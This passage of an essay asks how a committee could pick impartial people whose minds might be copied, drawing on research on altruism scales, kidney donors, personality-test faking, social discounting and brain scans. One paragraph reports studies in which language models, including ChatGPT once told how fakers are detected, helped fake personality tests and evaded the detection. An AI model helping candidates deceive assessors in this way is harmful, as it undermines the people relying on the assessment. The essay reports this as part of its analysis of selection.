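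On average, the donors had more empathic concern than both the controls and the effective altruists. Compared with the controls, they also had fewer psychopathic traits and less difficulty identifying their own feelings. The effective altruists did not differ reliably from the controls on most of these measures, although their averages tended to be lower. They were clearly worse than the controls at a task in which they had to identify a writer's feelings from a statement.

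This result bears on the earlier worry about a well-meaning ruler who doesn't understand other people's attachments. But reading feelings from a few sentences is only a small part of understanding people, and the effective altruists were only worse on average. According to The NonProfit Times, the study of pledgers found that they were better than other people at recognising fear in faces. Many effective altruists have taken the same pledge, so there is no good reason yet to think that they are generally bad at reading emotions.

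The effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than the controls, as pledgers do, and did better on two sets of reasoning problems. One was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. The donors did worse than the controls on that test but better on the other set, which covers common errors of judgment, so they were not poor reasoners in general.

Law and colleagues also asked whether, within each group, more empathic or more analytical people were more altruistic. They combined several questionnaires into an empathy score and several others into a reasoning score, then tested how each score related to seven measures of altruism. Empathy never significantly predicted less altruism, and it often predicted more. Among the effective altruists, for example, more empathic people chose the effective charity more often. Better reasoning usually predicted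 more altruism too.

These findings count against the idea that empathy gets in the way of wide concern, but the empathy score measures more than empathy. Only one of its four parts measures concern for people in trouble. Another measures how well a person knows her own feelings, and the other two measure a lack of psychopathic traits. The result may therefore partly reflect the unsurprising fact that people who don't exploit others are more generous.

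Among both effective altruists and controls, people with higher reasoning scores reported giving a smaller share of their income. The higher-scoring effective altruists also reported volunteering less. Law and colleagues suggest that people who reason more may think harder about what else they could do with the money, and that reasoning may have more effect on where people give than on how much. A committee should probably not accept strong reasoning in place of generosity, even among effective altruists.

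### What the scores predict

The effective altruists reported giving an average of 15.6% of their income to charity, compared with 10.5% for the donors and 3.7% for the controls. The effective altruists and the donors also both reported more than twice as much volunteering as the controls, though nobody checked any of these figures. Giving varied widely among the effective altruists, with an SD of 18 percentage points, so a few people who give very large shares probably raise the average. The researchers also recruited some of this group from people who had pledged a tenth of their income, which would raise the average too.

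The donors' figure is perhaps more impressive, because donating a kidney doesn't require giving money to charity. It suggests that the kidney donation was part of a general habit of helping people rather than a single extraordinary act.

A committee, however, would find a group's average less useful than knowing whether someone who scores 6 behaves better than someone who scores 5. Law and colleagues looked at what the scores predicted within each group. Among the effective altruists, those with higher impartial beneficence scores also scored higher on expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. They thought better of people who helped many distant strangers instead of someone closer, and they gave up more imaginary money for others in a social discounting task.

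Most of these correlations link one opinion to another. For example, the belief that it is wrong to keep money you don't need is nearly the same as the belief that people in rich countries should give away a substantial share of their income. Law and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but reply that the measures can't be mere copies of one another because none of the correlations was higher than .52. That is a fair reply, but two questionnaires can differ a good deal and still both measure what people say they believe.

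In the only task that involved real money, respondents made 16 choices between a charity that did a lot of good, for example by saving lives, and one that did less, for example by improving lives. The researchers picked one of each respondent's choices at random and donated a dollar to the charity chosen. Impartial beneficence did not predict these choices among the effective altruists or the donors. Moral expansiveness did predict them among the effective altruists, and there was weaker evidence that it did among the donors.

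The task is a poor test of whether people with high impartial beneficence scores act on their principles. The dollar came from the researchers, so respondents gave up nothing. They were choosing between more and less effective help, and someone can be impartial between people without being good at spotting the better charity. The success of moral expansiveness also deserves some caution, because Law and colleagues ran 84 separate analyses, relating four questionnaires to seven outcomes in three groups, and a few links would turn up by chance.

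Neither score predicted how much the effective altruists said they gave or volunteered. This looks more damaging, since impartial beneficence is supposed to involve sacrifice and giving is a real one, but there are two ordinary explanations. Many members pledge the same tenth, so their giving may depend more on the pledge than on how strongly they agree with the Oxford statements. Nearly all of them also probably score high, which makes any link harder to detect. If the score correlated at .4 with giving in the general public, but effective altruists' scores were only half as spread out, the correlation among them would fall to about .21, and a survey of 119 people would miss it about one time in three.

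Under these explanations, the score can still measure differences among the general public, but that doesn't help the committee much, because it would be choosing among people near the top, where small differences in score seem to be poor predictors of who gives more. The score might be good enough to remove the least impartial half of the applicants, but nothing in the survey suggests that the committee could use it to find the best of the rest.

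The effective altruists had higher impartial beneficence scores than the donors, but the donors were more generous in the social discounting task, in which people choose between a smaller reward for themselves and a larger one for somebody else. The donors also scored lower than the controls on effectiveness-focus but chose the more effective charity more often. If the committee had relied on what the donors said about effectiveness, it would have predicted the wrong choice.

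### Their close relationships

Even-handedness can come from indifference, so the committee also needs to know how high scorers treat the people closest to them. Some evidence about organ donors is reassuring. Law and colleagues cite a study of people close to such altruists (Amormino, Kagel, Li and Marsh, 2024). According to its title, these people do not report poorer relationships and are "similarly altruistic". This fits the survey, in which the donors had as much concern for friends and family as the controls did. The study is better evidence than the donors' own word, but it may miss people who disapproved of a donor's generosity to strangers and ended the relationship before anyone could ask them.

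The people close to the donors are similarly altruistic, so the donors' good relationships may depend partly on whom they live with. A man who admires his wife's decision to give a kidney to a stranger may not mind sometimes coming second, but the same conduct might hurt a husband who expected to come first.

There is much less evidence about effective altruists. They expressed less concern for friends and family and valued family loyalty less, but neither answer shows how they behave at home. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied what people think of those who act impartially. In some of their dilemmas, the impartial choice is what an effective altruist would recommend, such as spending money where it does more good. They conclude that effective altruists may meet "stumbling blocks" in how others see them. How strangers see effective altruists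 doesn't show whether their close relationships suffer, and Law and colleagues call for research on that question. They asked about the quality of close relationships in their own survey, but planned to report the answers separately.

Research on couples indirectly supports the view that wide concern and love can go together. *Values in Romantic Relationships* reports that people who more strongly endorse self-transcendence values, which put the welfare of others above one's own interests, have better relationships. This seems to be partly because they are readier to meet a partner's needs and value the relationship for its own sake. But these values include both benevolence, or concern for the people one sees often, and universalism, or concern for everyone, and the benefit may come entirely from benevolence. The finding is also weak evidence about organ donors, since Amormino and colleagues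 found that donors valued benevolence and universalism no more than the controls did.

A committee could learn more by interviewing candidates' families and old friends. It should ask them whether the candidate turns up when someone is ill and notices when someone is unhappy, as well as whether she treats everyone the same.

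## Whether candidates could fake a high score

Unlike candidates for copying, most of the people whose scores we have seen had little to gain from a high one. The researchers who built the expansive altruism scale warn that competitors could easily game it, and that it plausibly rewards self-deception and punishes humility. For competitions, they would prefer tests that require candidates to perform rather than describe themselves.

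High scores on the other measures are no harder to fake. Agreement counts as the impartial answer to all five Oxford statements on impartial beneficence, so a candidate gets the top score by answering 7 to each. In the allocation task he can divide the money equally every time, and on the Moral Expansiveness Scale he can put every entity in the inner circle.

### Faking, self-deception and the habit of agreeing

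A candidate can get an undeserved score without lying. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) describes two ways in which people make themselves look better on questionnaires. Impression management is a deliberate attempt to influence what others think, which is what psychologists usually mean by faking. Self-deceptive enhancement is unconscious and protects a person's good opinion of themselves.

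Candidates could score too high without lying if they are wrong about themselves, and threatening to punish liars would not change their answers. Suppose two candidates rate the statement that they would make significant sacrifices for needy strangers. Victor gives to charity twice a year but sincerely believes he would give up almost anything, so he answers 7. Nora has given away a fifth of her salary for ten years but keeps thinking about what else she could have given, so she answers 5. The committee would prefer Victor. An emulation of him would probably misjudge itself in the same way, and might favour his relatives for centuries while believing that it treated everyone alike.

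A third source of error is the habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* distinguishes between answering habits that people carry from one questionnaire to the next and distortions that depend on the situation, such as faking. Someone who habitually adds a point to every answer raises his expansive altruism score by one point, or 0.9 SDs, which would lift an average person into the top fifth.

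The usual remedy for habitual agreement is to reverse half the statements, so that its effects on the score cancel out. Neither the expansive altruism scale nor the Oxford scale does this. The habit may not be strong, though. Agreeing with the Oxford statements about harming some people to help others also raises the score, so people who agree out of habit should score high on both harm and expansive altruism, but the correlation between the two was only .02. Either few people agree out of habit, or the habit offsets a real tendency for altruists to reject harm.

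### What job applicants do

Employers often give personality tests to job applicants, so personnel psychologists have studied faking for decades. They usually report its effect as *d*, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. Much of their evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

In some experiments, researchers tell volunteers to fake. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, cite a 1999 meta-analysis of such experiments by Viswesvaran and Ones. Faking raised scores by 0.50 standard deviations when one group faked and another answered honestly, and by 0.70 when the same people did both. These experiments show how much people can fake when asked, but applicants may fake less because they are less willing to lie, or more because they care more about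 the result.

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared real job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 SDs higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion and 0.13 on openness. For some jobs, such as sales, the ranking of traits by size of difference was quite different, which suggests that applicants exaggerate whatever traits the job seems to require. These effects were smaller than those in the experiments. But Martínez and Salgado cite two later meta-analyses of applicants, with average effects of 0.53 and 0.70, so real applicants may fake about as much as volunteers do.

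Applicants tailor their answers to what a job requires, which is a problem for a committee selecting for impartiality. In an anonymous survey, people may have little reason to exaggerate their impartiality, since many of them think it right to put family first. Once a committee announces that it wants impartial people, applicants have a reason to exaggerate.

Applicants might also score differently from non-applicants without faking, for example if conscientious people apply for more jobs. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoided this problem by pooling 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as real applicants and once with little at stake. People scored 0.59 SDs higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 SDs higher on extraversion as applicants, according to *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?*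 (ITB Academic Tests, 2026).

Some people exaggerate a great deal and others not at all, so the committee can't just raise its cutoff and choose the same people it would have chosen from honest answers. *Do applicants fake?* asked people who had applied for a job to take the same test again honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants, depending on how large a difference between the two scores counted as faking.

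Uneven faking does much more damage. Suppose a committee shortlists everyone who scores at least two SDs above the honest average. A third of the candidates raise their scores by 1.8 SDs, and the rest answer honestly. The average rises by only 0.6 SDs, about as much as for conscientiousness in real applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the exaggerators are otherwise no different from anyone else, they make up 90% of the shortlist. Raising the cutoff to 2.5 SDs would increase their share to 95%, because even fewer honest people score that high.

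*Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* explains that exaggerated scores pile up at the maximum because questionnaires offer a limited number of answers. The Oxford scale therefore can't distinguish a candidate who honestly scores 7, the maximum, from one who fakes it.

Personality test scores appear to predict outcomes less well when people have a reason to fake. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, compared tests of existing employees, who have little at stake, with tests of applicants. In matched studies, scores correlated with the outcomes they were meant to predict at .27 for employees and .12 for applicants, which means they accounted for about 7% and 1.4% of the variation in those outcomes. The gap was much smaller in unmatched studies (.17 against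 .13), where other differences between the studies could have obscured it. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, reviewed the recent research and concluded that faking lowers validity but that tests keep some meaningful predictive power.

One reason faked scores remain useful to employers doesn't apply to copying minds. ITB Academic Tests mentions the view that a good faker can work out what an organisation expects and adapt to it, which are useful skills in many jobs. A salesman who charms the interviewer may well charm customers too. But a committee choosing whose mind to copy should be afraid of copying a candidate who knows how to tell it whatever it wants to hear.

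### Making the desired answer harder to find

On an ordinary questionnaire, a candidate can agree with every attractive statement. A *forced-choice* questionnaire makes him choose between statements that are about equally attractive. For example, he might have to say which of these describes him better:

- I treat strangers as fairly as I treat my friends.
- I keep my promises even when it costs me a great deal.

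Forced-choice tests ask people to choose between answers that look equally good, in the hope that they will choose the true one. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies that had used matched forced-choice and ordinary versions of a test. Faking raised scores by 0.75 SDs on the ordinary versions and 0.41 on the forced-choice ones. For traits that the situation made desirable, the figures were 0.99 and 0.61. When people faked, forced-choice scores also predicted behaviour better. So forced choice removes somewhat less than half of the exaggeration, and a smaller share for the traits people most want to show.

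Cao and Drasgow report a far better result in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, where high stakes had an overall effect of only 0.06 SDs on forced-choice scores. Martínez and Salgado object that much of the data came from a single study of more than 120,000 people. In that study, the supposedly honest group took the test alongside others that counted towards real selection, and nobody told them that this one was only for research. If they faked too, comparing them with applicants would show little difference, however much faking there was.

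In their meta-analysis, Martínez and Salgado found average effects of 0.46 and 0.12 SDs in experiments, but −0.14 and −0.25 in real selection. Taken at face value, the negative figures mean that people in real selection scored slightly lower than the honest comparison groups, so faking on these tests may be partly a laboratory phenomenon. That is encouraging, but the applicants wanted ordinary jobs and may not have known which traits the employer cared about most.

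A committee choosing whose mind to copy could hardly keep its main criterion secret. Anyone who knew it wanted impartiality would choose the statement about strangers over the one about promises, however attractive both were. The committee might do better to announce that it cares equally about both traits. Fakers could then raise their score on one trait only by lowering their score on the other, but honest candidates who had plenty of both would face the same trade-off.

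The format has another drawback. In its purest form, called *ipsative*, a forced-choice questionnaire only ranks a person's traits against one another. A candidate who is very fair and even more reliable would get a lower score for fairness than one who is slightly fair and not at all reliable. That would be fine for career advice, but the committee has to compare candidates. Other designs allow such comparisons, but Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, found that the more ipsative a test was, the better it resisted faking and the worse it measured the traits.

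### Lie scales, warnings and help from AI

A committee could try to catch lies instead of preventing them. *Social desirability scales* contain statements that sound virtuous but are true of almost nobody, such as "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". Psychologists have traditionally treated people who agree with many such statements as liars. But a few people really do live that way, and the committee would be looking for someone rather like them, so a rule that disqualified implausibly virtuous candidates might exclude the best one.

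Lanz and colleagues compared people's scores on these scales with their behavior in economic games, where they could keep money or use it to benefit others. If high scorers were mostly exaggerating, they should have been less generous, and if they were mostly virtuous, they should have been more generous. Across 41 samples with 8,980 people, the correlation between scores and generosity was close to zero. A committee therefore doesn't seem able to use the scales to decide whom to trust or suspect. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management* similarly reports that such scales often fail to measure faking and partly measure personality instead. ITB Academic Tests adds that using them to adjust personality scores often doesn't improve those scores and can make them less valid.

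Another method is to ask people whether they know of things that don't exist. The committee might ask candidates about an invented charity and distrust anyone who claimed to admire its work. This catches some boasters, but *Faking Personality Assessment*, a paper by the test publisher Hogrefe, notes that people with greater cognitive ability tend to claim more familiarity with invented items. The method could therefore count against clever candidates, and it wouldn't catch anyone who had learned to expect such questions.

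It would be easier to warn candidates against faking. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations on average. Warnings meant to reduce people's ability and opportunity to fake, as well as their motivation, worked best, reducing it by 0.36. But warnings worked least well in recruitment settings, and Moon and colleagues expect every type to fail in some contexts. ITB Academic Tests points out that warnings may also make honest but self-critical people anxious. Nora might lower her answers further for fear of overstating her generosity, while someone who had decided to lie about his values for a chance at enormous power would probably take the risk.

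Candidates can also get help from AI. Hogrefe describes two studies from 2024 in which language models, given a job description, produced more suitable personality profiles than people trying to fake. In a third study, from 2025, ChatGPT did not consistently do better than people. But after the researchers told it how fakers are detected, it claimed much less familiarity with things that don't exist. Forced-choice questions were harder for both people and AI to fake. Newer models are more capable than those in the studies, so these results may understate the help available now. (Hogrefe has a commercial interest in both the problem and the remedies.) A committee could ban computers from the exam room, but candidates could still spend months rehearsing with an AI beforehand.

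### One genuine candidate in a hundred

If impartial people are rare, even a modest rate of successful faking can mean that most people who pass the test are fakers. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1 in 100 is truly impartial. At best, all 100 of them pass. If 20% of the other 9,900 fake successfully, another 1,980 pass. Only 100 of the 2,080 people who pass, or about 5%, are then truly impartial.

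In general, if *g* is the share of candidates who are genuine and *f* is the share of the rest who fake successfully, then

share of passers who are genuine = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*).

The table shows the result for several assumed values.

| Others who fake successfully | 1 in 1,000 is genuine | 1 in 100 is genuine | 1 in 10 is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 36% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 69% |
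| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |

If only 1 candidate in 100 is genuine, the committee would have to keep successful faking down to about 1% of the others for even half of the passers to be genuine. The assumed 20% is not especially pessimistic, since a larger share of job applicants raised their scores, though many of those applicants had probably not raised their scores enough to pass a demanding test. Assuming that every genuine candidate passes is optimistic, because some may answer as modestly as Nora. If half of the genuine candidates failed, only about 2.5% of the passers would be genuine.

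A candidate who passes the test is still five times as likely to be impartial as a random applicant. But the test also removes the 79% of applicants who are partial and either answer honestly or fake badly, which leaves a shortlist on which 95% are successful fakers. A lottery among all the applicants would very probably select a partial person too, but there would be only a 20% chance that she was a good liar.

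Whether choosing a high scorer is better than a lottery depends on how much worse it is to copy a skilled liar than an ordinary person who puts her family first. Some fakers would only be nervous people who exaggerated slightly, but others would be hiding what they meant to do with power. I think a few of those could easily outweigh the benefit of a few more genuine candidates.

The committee could give several tests. If each let through 20% of the remaining fakers, 20% of those who passed two tests would be genuine, and 56% of those who passed three. This works only if a faker's success on one test doesn't predict success on the next, but people who can fake one questionnaire can probably fake another. A second test would help much more if it required something different, such as a record of personal sacrifice.

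### Why the stakes are higher than for any job

A job applicant who exaggerates his conscientiousness might earn a better salary for a few years, but his employer will probably notice if he keeps missing deadlines, and can dismiss him. A person whose copy ran a large part of the world would gain far more, and there might be nobody left who could dismiss the copy. The effect sizes for faking in job selection are therefore probably too low for this case. Few job applicants hire a coach for months, but a candidate for copying might prepare for years, and a government or a rich family might groom someone for the role.

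Ambitious and malevolent people have the most to gain from faking a high score, and malevolent people may also have fewer scruples about it. Someone who wants to enrich his family or rule over his enemies gets what he wants only if the committee chooses him. A truly impartial person has little reason to mind if the committee chooses someone equally impartial and competent, because the same values will guide the copy. In the example of the 10,000 applicants, 1% were genuine candidates, but a public competition might attract so many power-seekers that the share would fall well below that.

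Impartial people can also have a motive to lie. A utilitarian might believe that she would rule better than her rivals, and that the welfare of billions justifies a few false answers. The Oxford scale wouldn't detect this willingness to lie, because its designers left out the statements about lying and promises. If her more scrupulous colleagues answered honestly, she might rank above them all, and the committee would select the impartial candidate most willing to deceive it for a good cause.

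### Looking for people who have not applied

A committee could avoid much of this by seeking out candidates instead of inviting applications. It might start with people who had answered questionnaires years earlier for ordinary research, when they had no reason to think a high score would benefit them. In the example with 10,000 people, if inflated scores let only 2% of the others pass, 34% of those who passed would be genuine instead of 5%. Most of the people with inflated scores would also be self-deceivers like Victor, or people who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, so the shortlist would no longer be full of skilled liars.

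Some evidence from job selection supports this. Loy and colleagues found that scores predicted behaviour better in low-stakes settings than in high-stakes ones. Hu and Connelly found less faking in studies where people took the test at low stakes first and as applicants later. Perhaps people who have already given an honest answer are reluctant to contradict it, although the two kinds of study may have differed in other ways.

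The committee could also use the score only to screen out people who score very low. ITB Academic Tests recommends using personality tests this way, rather than to rank those at the top, where faking does the most harm. Few people would pretend to care less about foreigners than they do, so the committee can probably believe someone who says that foreigners' lives mean nothing to him. Among applicants, such a screen would mainly remove candid people and leave the liars. If the committee instead screened people who had never heard of the selection, it would remove some of the most parochial ones without giving dishonest people an advantage.

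If the committee searched old surveys, it would often be unable to find out who gave the best answers, because most researchers promise their participants anonymity. People who did agree to be identified might already have been trying to impress someone. The method might also work only once, because after the public learned how the committee had found its first candidate, anyone who filled in a questionnaire about impartial beneficence would have a reason to exaggerate. Later committees could rely only on answers from before the first search.

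## Evidence that is harder to fake

Even an honest answer in an old survey is only a self-report. Choices that require a person to give something up are better evidence, and psychologists have a standard task for collecting them.

### What people give up for someone distant

The task measures social discounting, which is how much less people will give up for someone who is more distant from them. Researchers ask a participant to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to her. Number 1 is her closest friend or relative, and number 100 is somebody she might recognise without knowing the name. For several people on the list, she chooses between a sum for herself alone and $75 each for herself and the other person. If she shares when she could have kept $125, but not when she could have kept $135, researchers put her switching point at $130. This means she will forgo up to $55 so that the other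 person gets $75.

Jones and Rachlin found in *Social Discounting* (2006) that the amount people forgo falls along a hyperbola as distance grows:

*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount a person will forgo, *N* is the other person's place on the list, *V* is the amount she would forgo for someone at zero distance, and *k* is how steeply the amount falls as *N* increases. The amount drops to half of *V* when *N* equals 1/*k*.

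Two imaginary people, Omar and Grace, both have a *V* of $80. Omar's *k* is high, at 0.05, and Grace's is low, at 0.01.

| | 1st person | 20th person | 100th person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar (*k* = 0.05) | $76 | $40 | $13 |
| Grace (*k* = 0.01) | $79 | $67 | $40 |

Grace and Omar treat their closest friends almost identically, but Grace gives up three times as much as Omar for the 100th person. A committee would need to know *V* as well as *k*, because a miser who would forgo only $2, no matter who benefits, has a *k* of zero. *Social discounting of pain* similarly separates how steeply concern falls with distance from a general altruism that doesn't depend on distance.

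The curve is a guide only within the range researchers have tested. If we extended it to a millionth person, even Grace would forgo less than one cent, which can't be right for people who have given a kidney to an anonymous stranger.

Kidney donors look a good deal like Grace. Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and colleagues gave the task to 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 39 who had not. Georgetown University (2017), where Vekaria and Marsh worked, reported that the donors would sacrifice as much for the 100th person as other people would for the 20th. If both groups had the same *V*, the donors' *k* was about a fifth of the others'. The donors placed strangers just as far from themselves on a screen as other people did, so they apparently saw strangers as equally distant but cared more about them.

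In a commentary on the study, Kalenscher (2017) pointed out that the money was imaginary. He added that the donors presumably knew they were in the study because of their altruism, and might have chosen what the experimenters expected.

Later work from the same laboratory largely answers the point about money. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (2024), tested 59 donors and 71 controls. Participants knew that the researchers would pay out a tenth of the amounts in one randomly chosen decision, and the donors again discounted less. Nobody stood to lose more than about $8, but using larger imaginary sums may not distort the results much. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, randomly assigned 117 students to a paid or an unpaid version and found only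 weak evidence that payment made a difference. Kalenscher's other doubt remains, because the donors were recruited from the laboratory's own database and could easily guess what the researchers were interested in.

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test, reported in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*. They gave an unpaid version to 58 controls and 217 people who had made a rare sacrifice to help others. After adjustment for age and sex, people who had given a kidney to a stranger had a *k* about a quarter of the controls', with a plausible range of a tenth to two thirds. Liver donors, aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone they chose also discounted less than the controls. For marrow donors and people with medals for heroic rescues, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

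### Taking from a friend to give to a stranger

Someone with a low *k* is unselfish towards distant people, but may still strongly favor her friends over them when she has to choose. Amormino and colleagues therefore added a task in which the participant gains nothing. She might choose between $145 for her closest friend or relative and $75 each for that person and number 50 on her list. If she chooses the split, the person closest to her gets $70 less so that somebody she hardly knows can get $75.

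The donors split the money more often than the controls did. Across the two tasks, the researchers compared the groups on 28 pairings, 21 between two people on the list and seven between the participant and someone on it. In 26 of the 28, the donors gave the more distant person significantly more than the controls did. The new task is much closer to what a committee wants to know than anything on the Oxford scale, but the donors' impartial beneficence scores on that scale didn't predict which of them favoured a friend in the task. Their social discounting predicted it well, partly because the two tasks are so alike and the donors did both in one session. Donors also tend to have high impartial beneficence scores, which makes it harder for the score to predict differences among them.

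Amormino and colleagues suggest that the donors chose for their friends as they would have chosen for themselves. The donors seem to have guessed right, because their friends were unusually generous too. A copied mind in charge of a whole society would make such choices for people who had not chosen it as a friend. Many of them would not want to give up $70 for a near-stranger, and the mind might take their money without feeling that it had done anything wrong.

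In a competition, candidates could fake both tasks as easily as a questionnaire. A cost exposes a faker only if it exceeds what the prize is worth to him, and a man who hopes to have his mind copied and put in charge of the world will give up $80, or even $80,000. No laboratory could afford stakes high enough to deter him. The tasks would still be useful with people who didn't know about the prize or who made their choices before it existed.

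### What candidates did before there was a prize

Some people have already made large sacrifices for strangers with nothing like this to gain. The pool is small. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites estimates of more than 1,000 kidney donations to strangers in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. A committee could add people who have given away a large share of their income for many years, and could check their claims against tax records. Years of giving may be better evidence than one operation, because the giver has had many chances to stop.

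Conduct can reveal people whom questionnaires miss. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* compared kidney donors with controls and found no difference in self-reported altruism or total empathy. Rhoads and colleagues report that donors and rescuers usually say in interviews that there is nothing special about them, and that anyone in their position would have done the same. (Law and colleagues did find more empathic concern among donors, so questionnaires don't always miss them.)

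A record of sacrifice is weaker evidence of a person's reasons. Harold Mintz, who took part in a study of kidney donors' brains that Marsh led, told his story in Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* (2014). In 1988 he and his wife were at a shopping mall when he passed two parents with a sign asking people to save their daughter, who had leukaemia and needed bone marrow. The couple gave blood to see whether either of them matched, but neither did, and he later saw the girl's obituary. He remembered her, and his own father's death from cancer, and in 2000 he gave a kidney to a stranger, who turned out to be an Ethiopian refugee. Mintz's gift showed none of the partiality that a committee might worry about, but it seems to have begun with seeing one family in need. Another donor might have started from a calculation about total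 welfare, and a copy of that donor could behave quite differently in power.

Having no record of sacrifice is only weak evidence against a candidate. A woman with diabetes can't donate a kidney, and a man who supports four relatives on a cleaner's wage can't give away a fifth of it. Someone who donates anonymously probably isn't trying to impress anyone, but the committee may never learn about the donation.

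The evidence loses most of its value once people know that it counts. Suppose 1 person in 100 is impartial enough to copy, and such people are 20 times as likely as others to have given a kidney to a stranger. About 17% of donors will then be suitable. If the committee announces that it prefers donors, ambitious people will start to donate too. If so many donate that impartial people are only 1.5 times as likely as others to be donors, the share of suitable people among donors falls to about 1.5%, barely above the 1% in the general population. The announcement would also offer power in exchange for organs, and nearly every country forbids offering money for them.

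A committee could count only acts that took place before anyone could realistically hope for such a reward. A few people have discussed online whose mind to copy first, but it's very unlikely that anyone has donated a kidney because of it, so for now old records are about as clean as this kind of evidence can be. Combining records would make them more convincing. If impartial people were 20 times as likely as others to have donated a kidney and, independently, 20 times as likely to have given away a fifth of their income for a decade, about 80% of the people who had done both would be suitable. In practice the two acts are not independent, since a wish for admiration or pressure from friends could lead someone to do both.

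These records mostly show what people will do with their own bodies and money. A kidney donor might still appoint her son to a job he couldn't do. The committee should therefore look just as hard for candidates who have held power over others and had the chance to misuse it, such as a headteacher with a nephew on the waiting list or an official whose brother bid for a contract. Few archives record that somebody declined to do a favour, so the committee would have to ask people who were there.

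### What other people have seen

People who know a candidate well have watched her when she wasn't trying to pass a test. Their reports are useful only if they can recognise impartiality and are willing to be honest about whether she shows it.

The general public seems to have a mistaken picture of very altruistic people. Rhoads and colleagues asked two representative samples of about 200 Americans each how kidney donors, rescuers and similar groups differ from the average person on six personality traits. Both samples expected the altruists to be more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience, and higher in honesty-humility, which is a reluctance to exploit others. The altruists actually stood out only in honesty-humility. The public was right on five of the six traits for former Miss America contestants, so its mistakes about altruists were not just a general failure to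 judge rare people. An interviewer with the same expectations would tend to prefer a charming, well-organised candidate to a shy, untidy one who had donated a kidney.

Friends can judge a candidate on much more than a stereotype, but they may dislike the trait the committee is looking for. Amormino and colleagues cite experiments in which people who help distant others ahead of less needy friends and relatives were rated less warm, less moral and less trustworthy than those who put close people first. Raters also thought such people would make worse friends, unless the raters were fairly impartial themselves. A low rating from a candidate's brother might therefore mean that she is cold, or that she once refused to get him a job.

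The same researchers asked the person closest to each donor about their relationship, but not about the donor's character. On a scale from −4 to 4, the donors' partners and friends expressed 0.29 points less satisfaction and affection than the controls' partners and friends did, after adjustment for age, income and gender. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the true gap could be anything from zero to about two thirds of a point. This is a little reassuring about how donors treat the people they love. But neither this study nor the one by Rhoads and colleagues tested whether friends can tell how impartial somebody is, which the committee would need to know before relying on friends' judgments.

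Asking witnesses to describe incidents would probably work better than asking them for ratings. A witness asked "Is she fair?" is likely to give a compliment, but other people can confirm the answer to "What happened when your cousin applied to her department?"

Witnesses may also have a stake in the result. Relatives have the most to gain from calling a candidate impartial when he would favour them, and they have no special reason to praise a candidate who is truly impartial. The committee should give little weight to a son's glowing reference. It might learn more from a nephew who complains that his aunt could have helped him and wouldn't. Former subordinates and rivals would also be useful, if the committee reaches them before anyone can bribe them.

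### Brain scans of kidney donors

Brain measures sound attractive because a candidate can't change the size of a brain region by lying, though he can rehearse a story and coach his friends. Several studies have found brain differences between kidney donors and other people.

In 2014, Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who had never donated an organ. They concentrated on the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that is important for processing emotion. The donors' right amygdala was 8% larger, according to Discover's *Seat of Selflessness Found in Brains of Extreme Altruists*, and responded more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. Donors were also relatively better at recognising the fear in them. Marsh had earlier found the opposite pattern in people with psychopathic traits. But most of the tests found no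 difference between the two groups' brains, according to the public radio station KUNR (2014).

The laboratory next studied pain. Participants lay in a scanner and watched a stranger wait for, and then feel, painful pressure on her thumbnail. Later they had the same done to them. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress*, with 25 donors and 27 controls, found that the donors' responses to their own distress and to the stranger's overlapped more in the anterior insula, a region involved in feeling pain and fear. O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, applied a finer method to data from 29 donors and 28 controls in the same experiment. They trained a program to tell from a participant's brain activity when she was about to be hurt, then tested whether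 it could also tell when she was watching the stranger wait to be hurt. It did this better for donors than for controls. Because both papers used the same experiment, the second adds detail but does not independently confirm the first. Donors and controls rated the stranger's pain about the same, so the scans showed a difference that the ratings did not.

*Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) reports brain scans of 77 donors and controls during the social discounting task. The researchers wanted to know whether donors feel the usual selfish impulse and overcome it with effort, or simply value strangers more. They found no sign of extra effort. The groups differed in the amygdala and the rostral anterior cingulate, where activity followed the value that the discounting curve assigned to the other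 person's welfare. This would be good news for a committee, since a copy that has to resist selfish impulses may one day stop resisting them. Training 25 of the controls in loving-kindness meditation didn't make them more generous.

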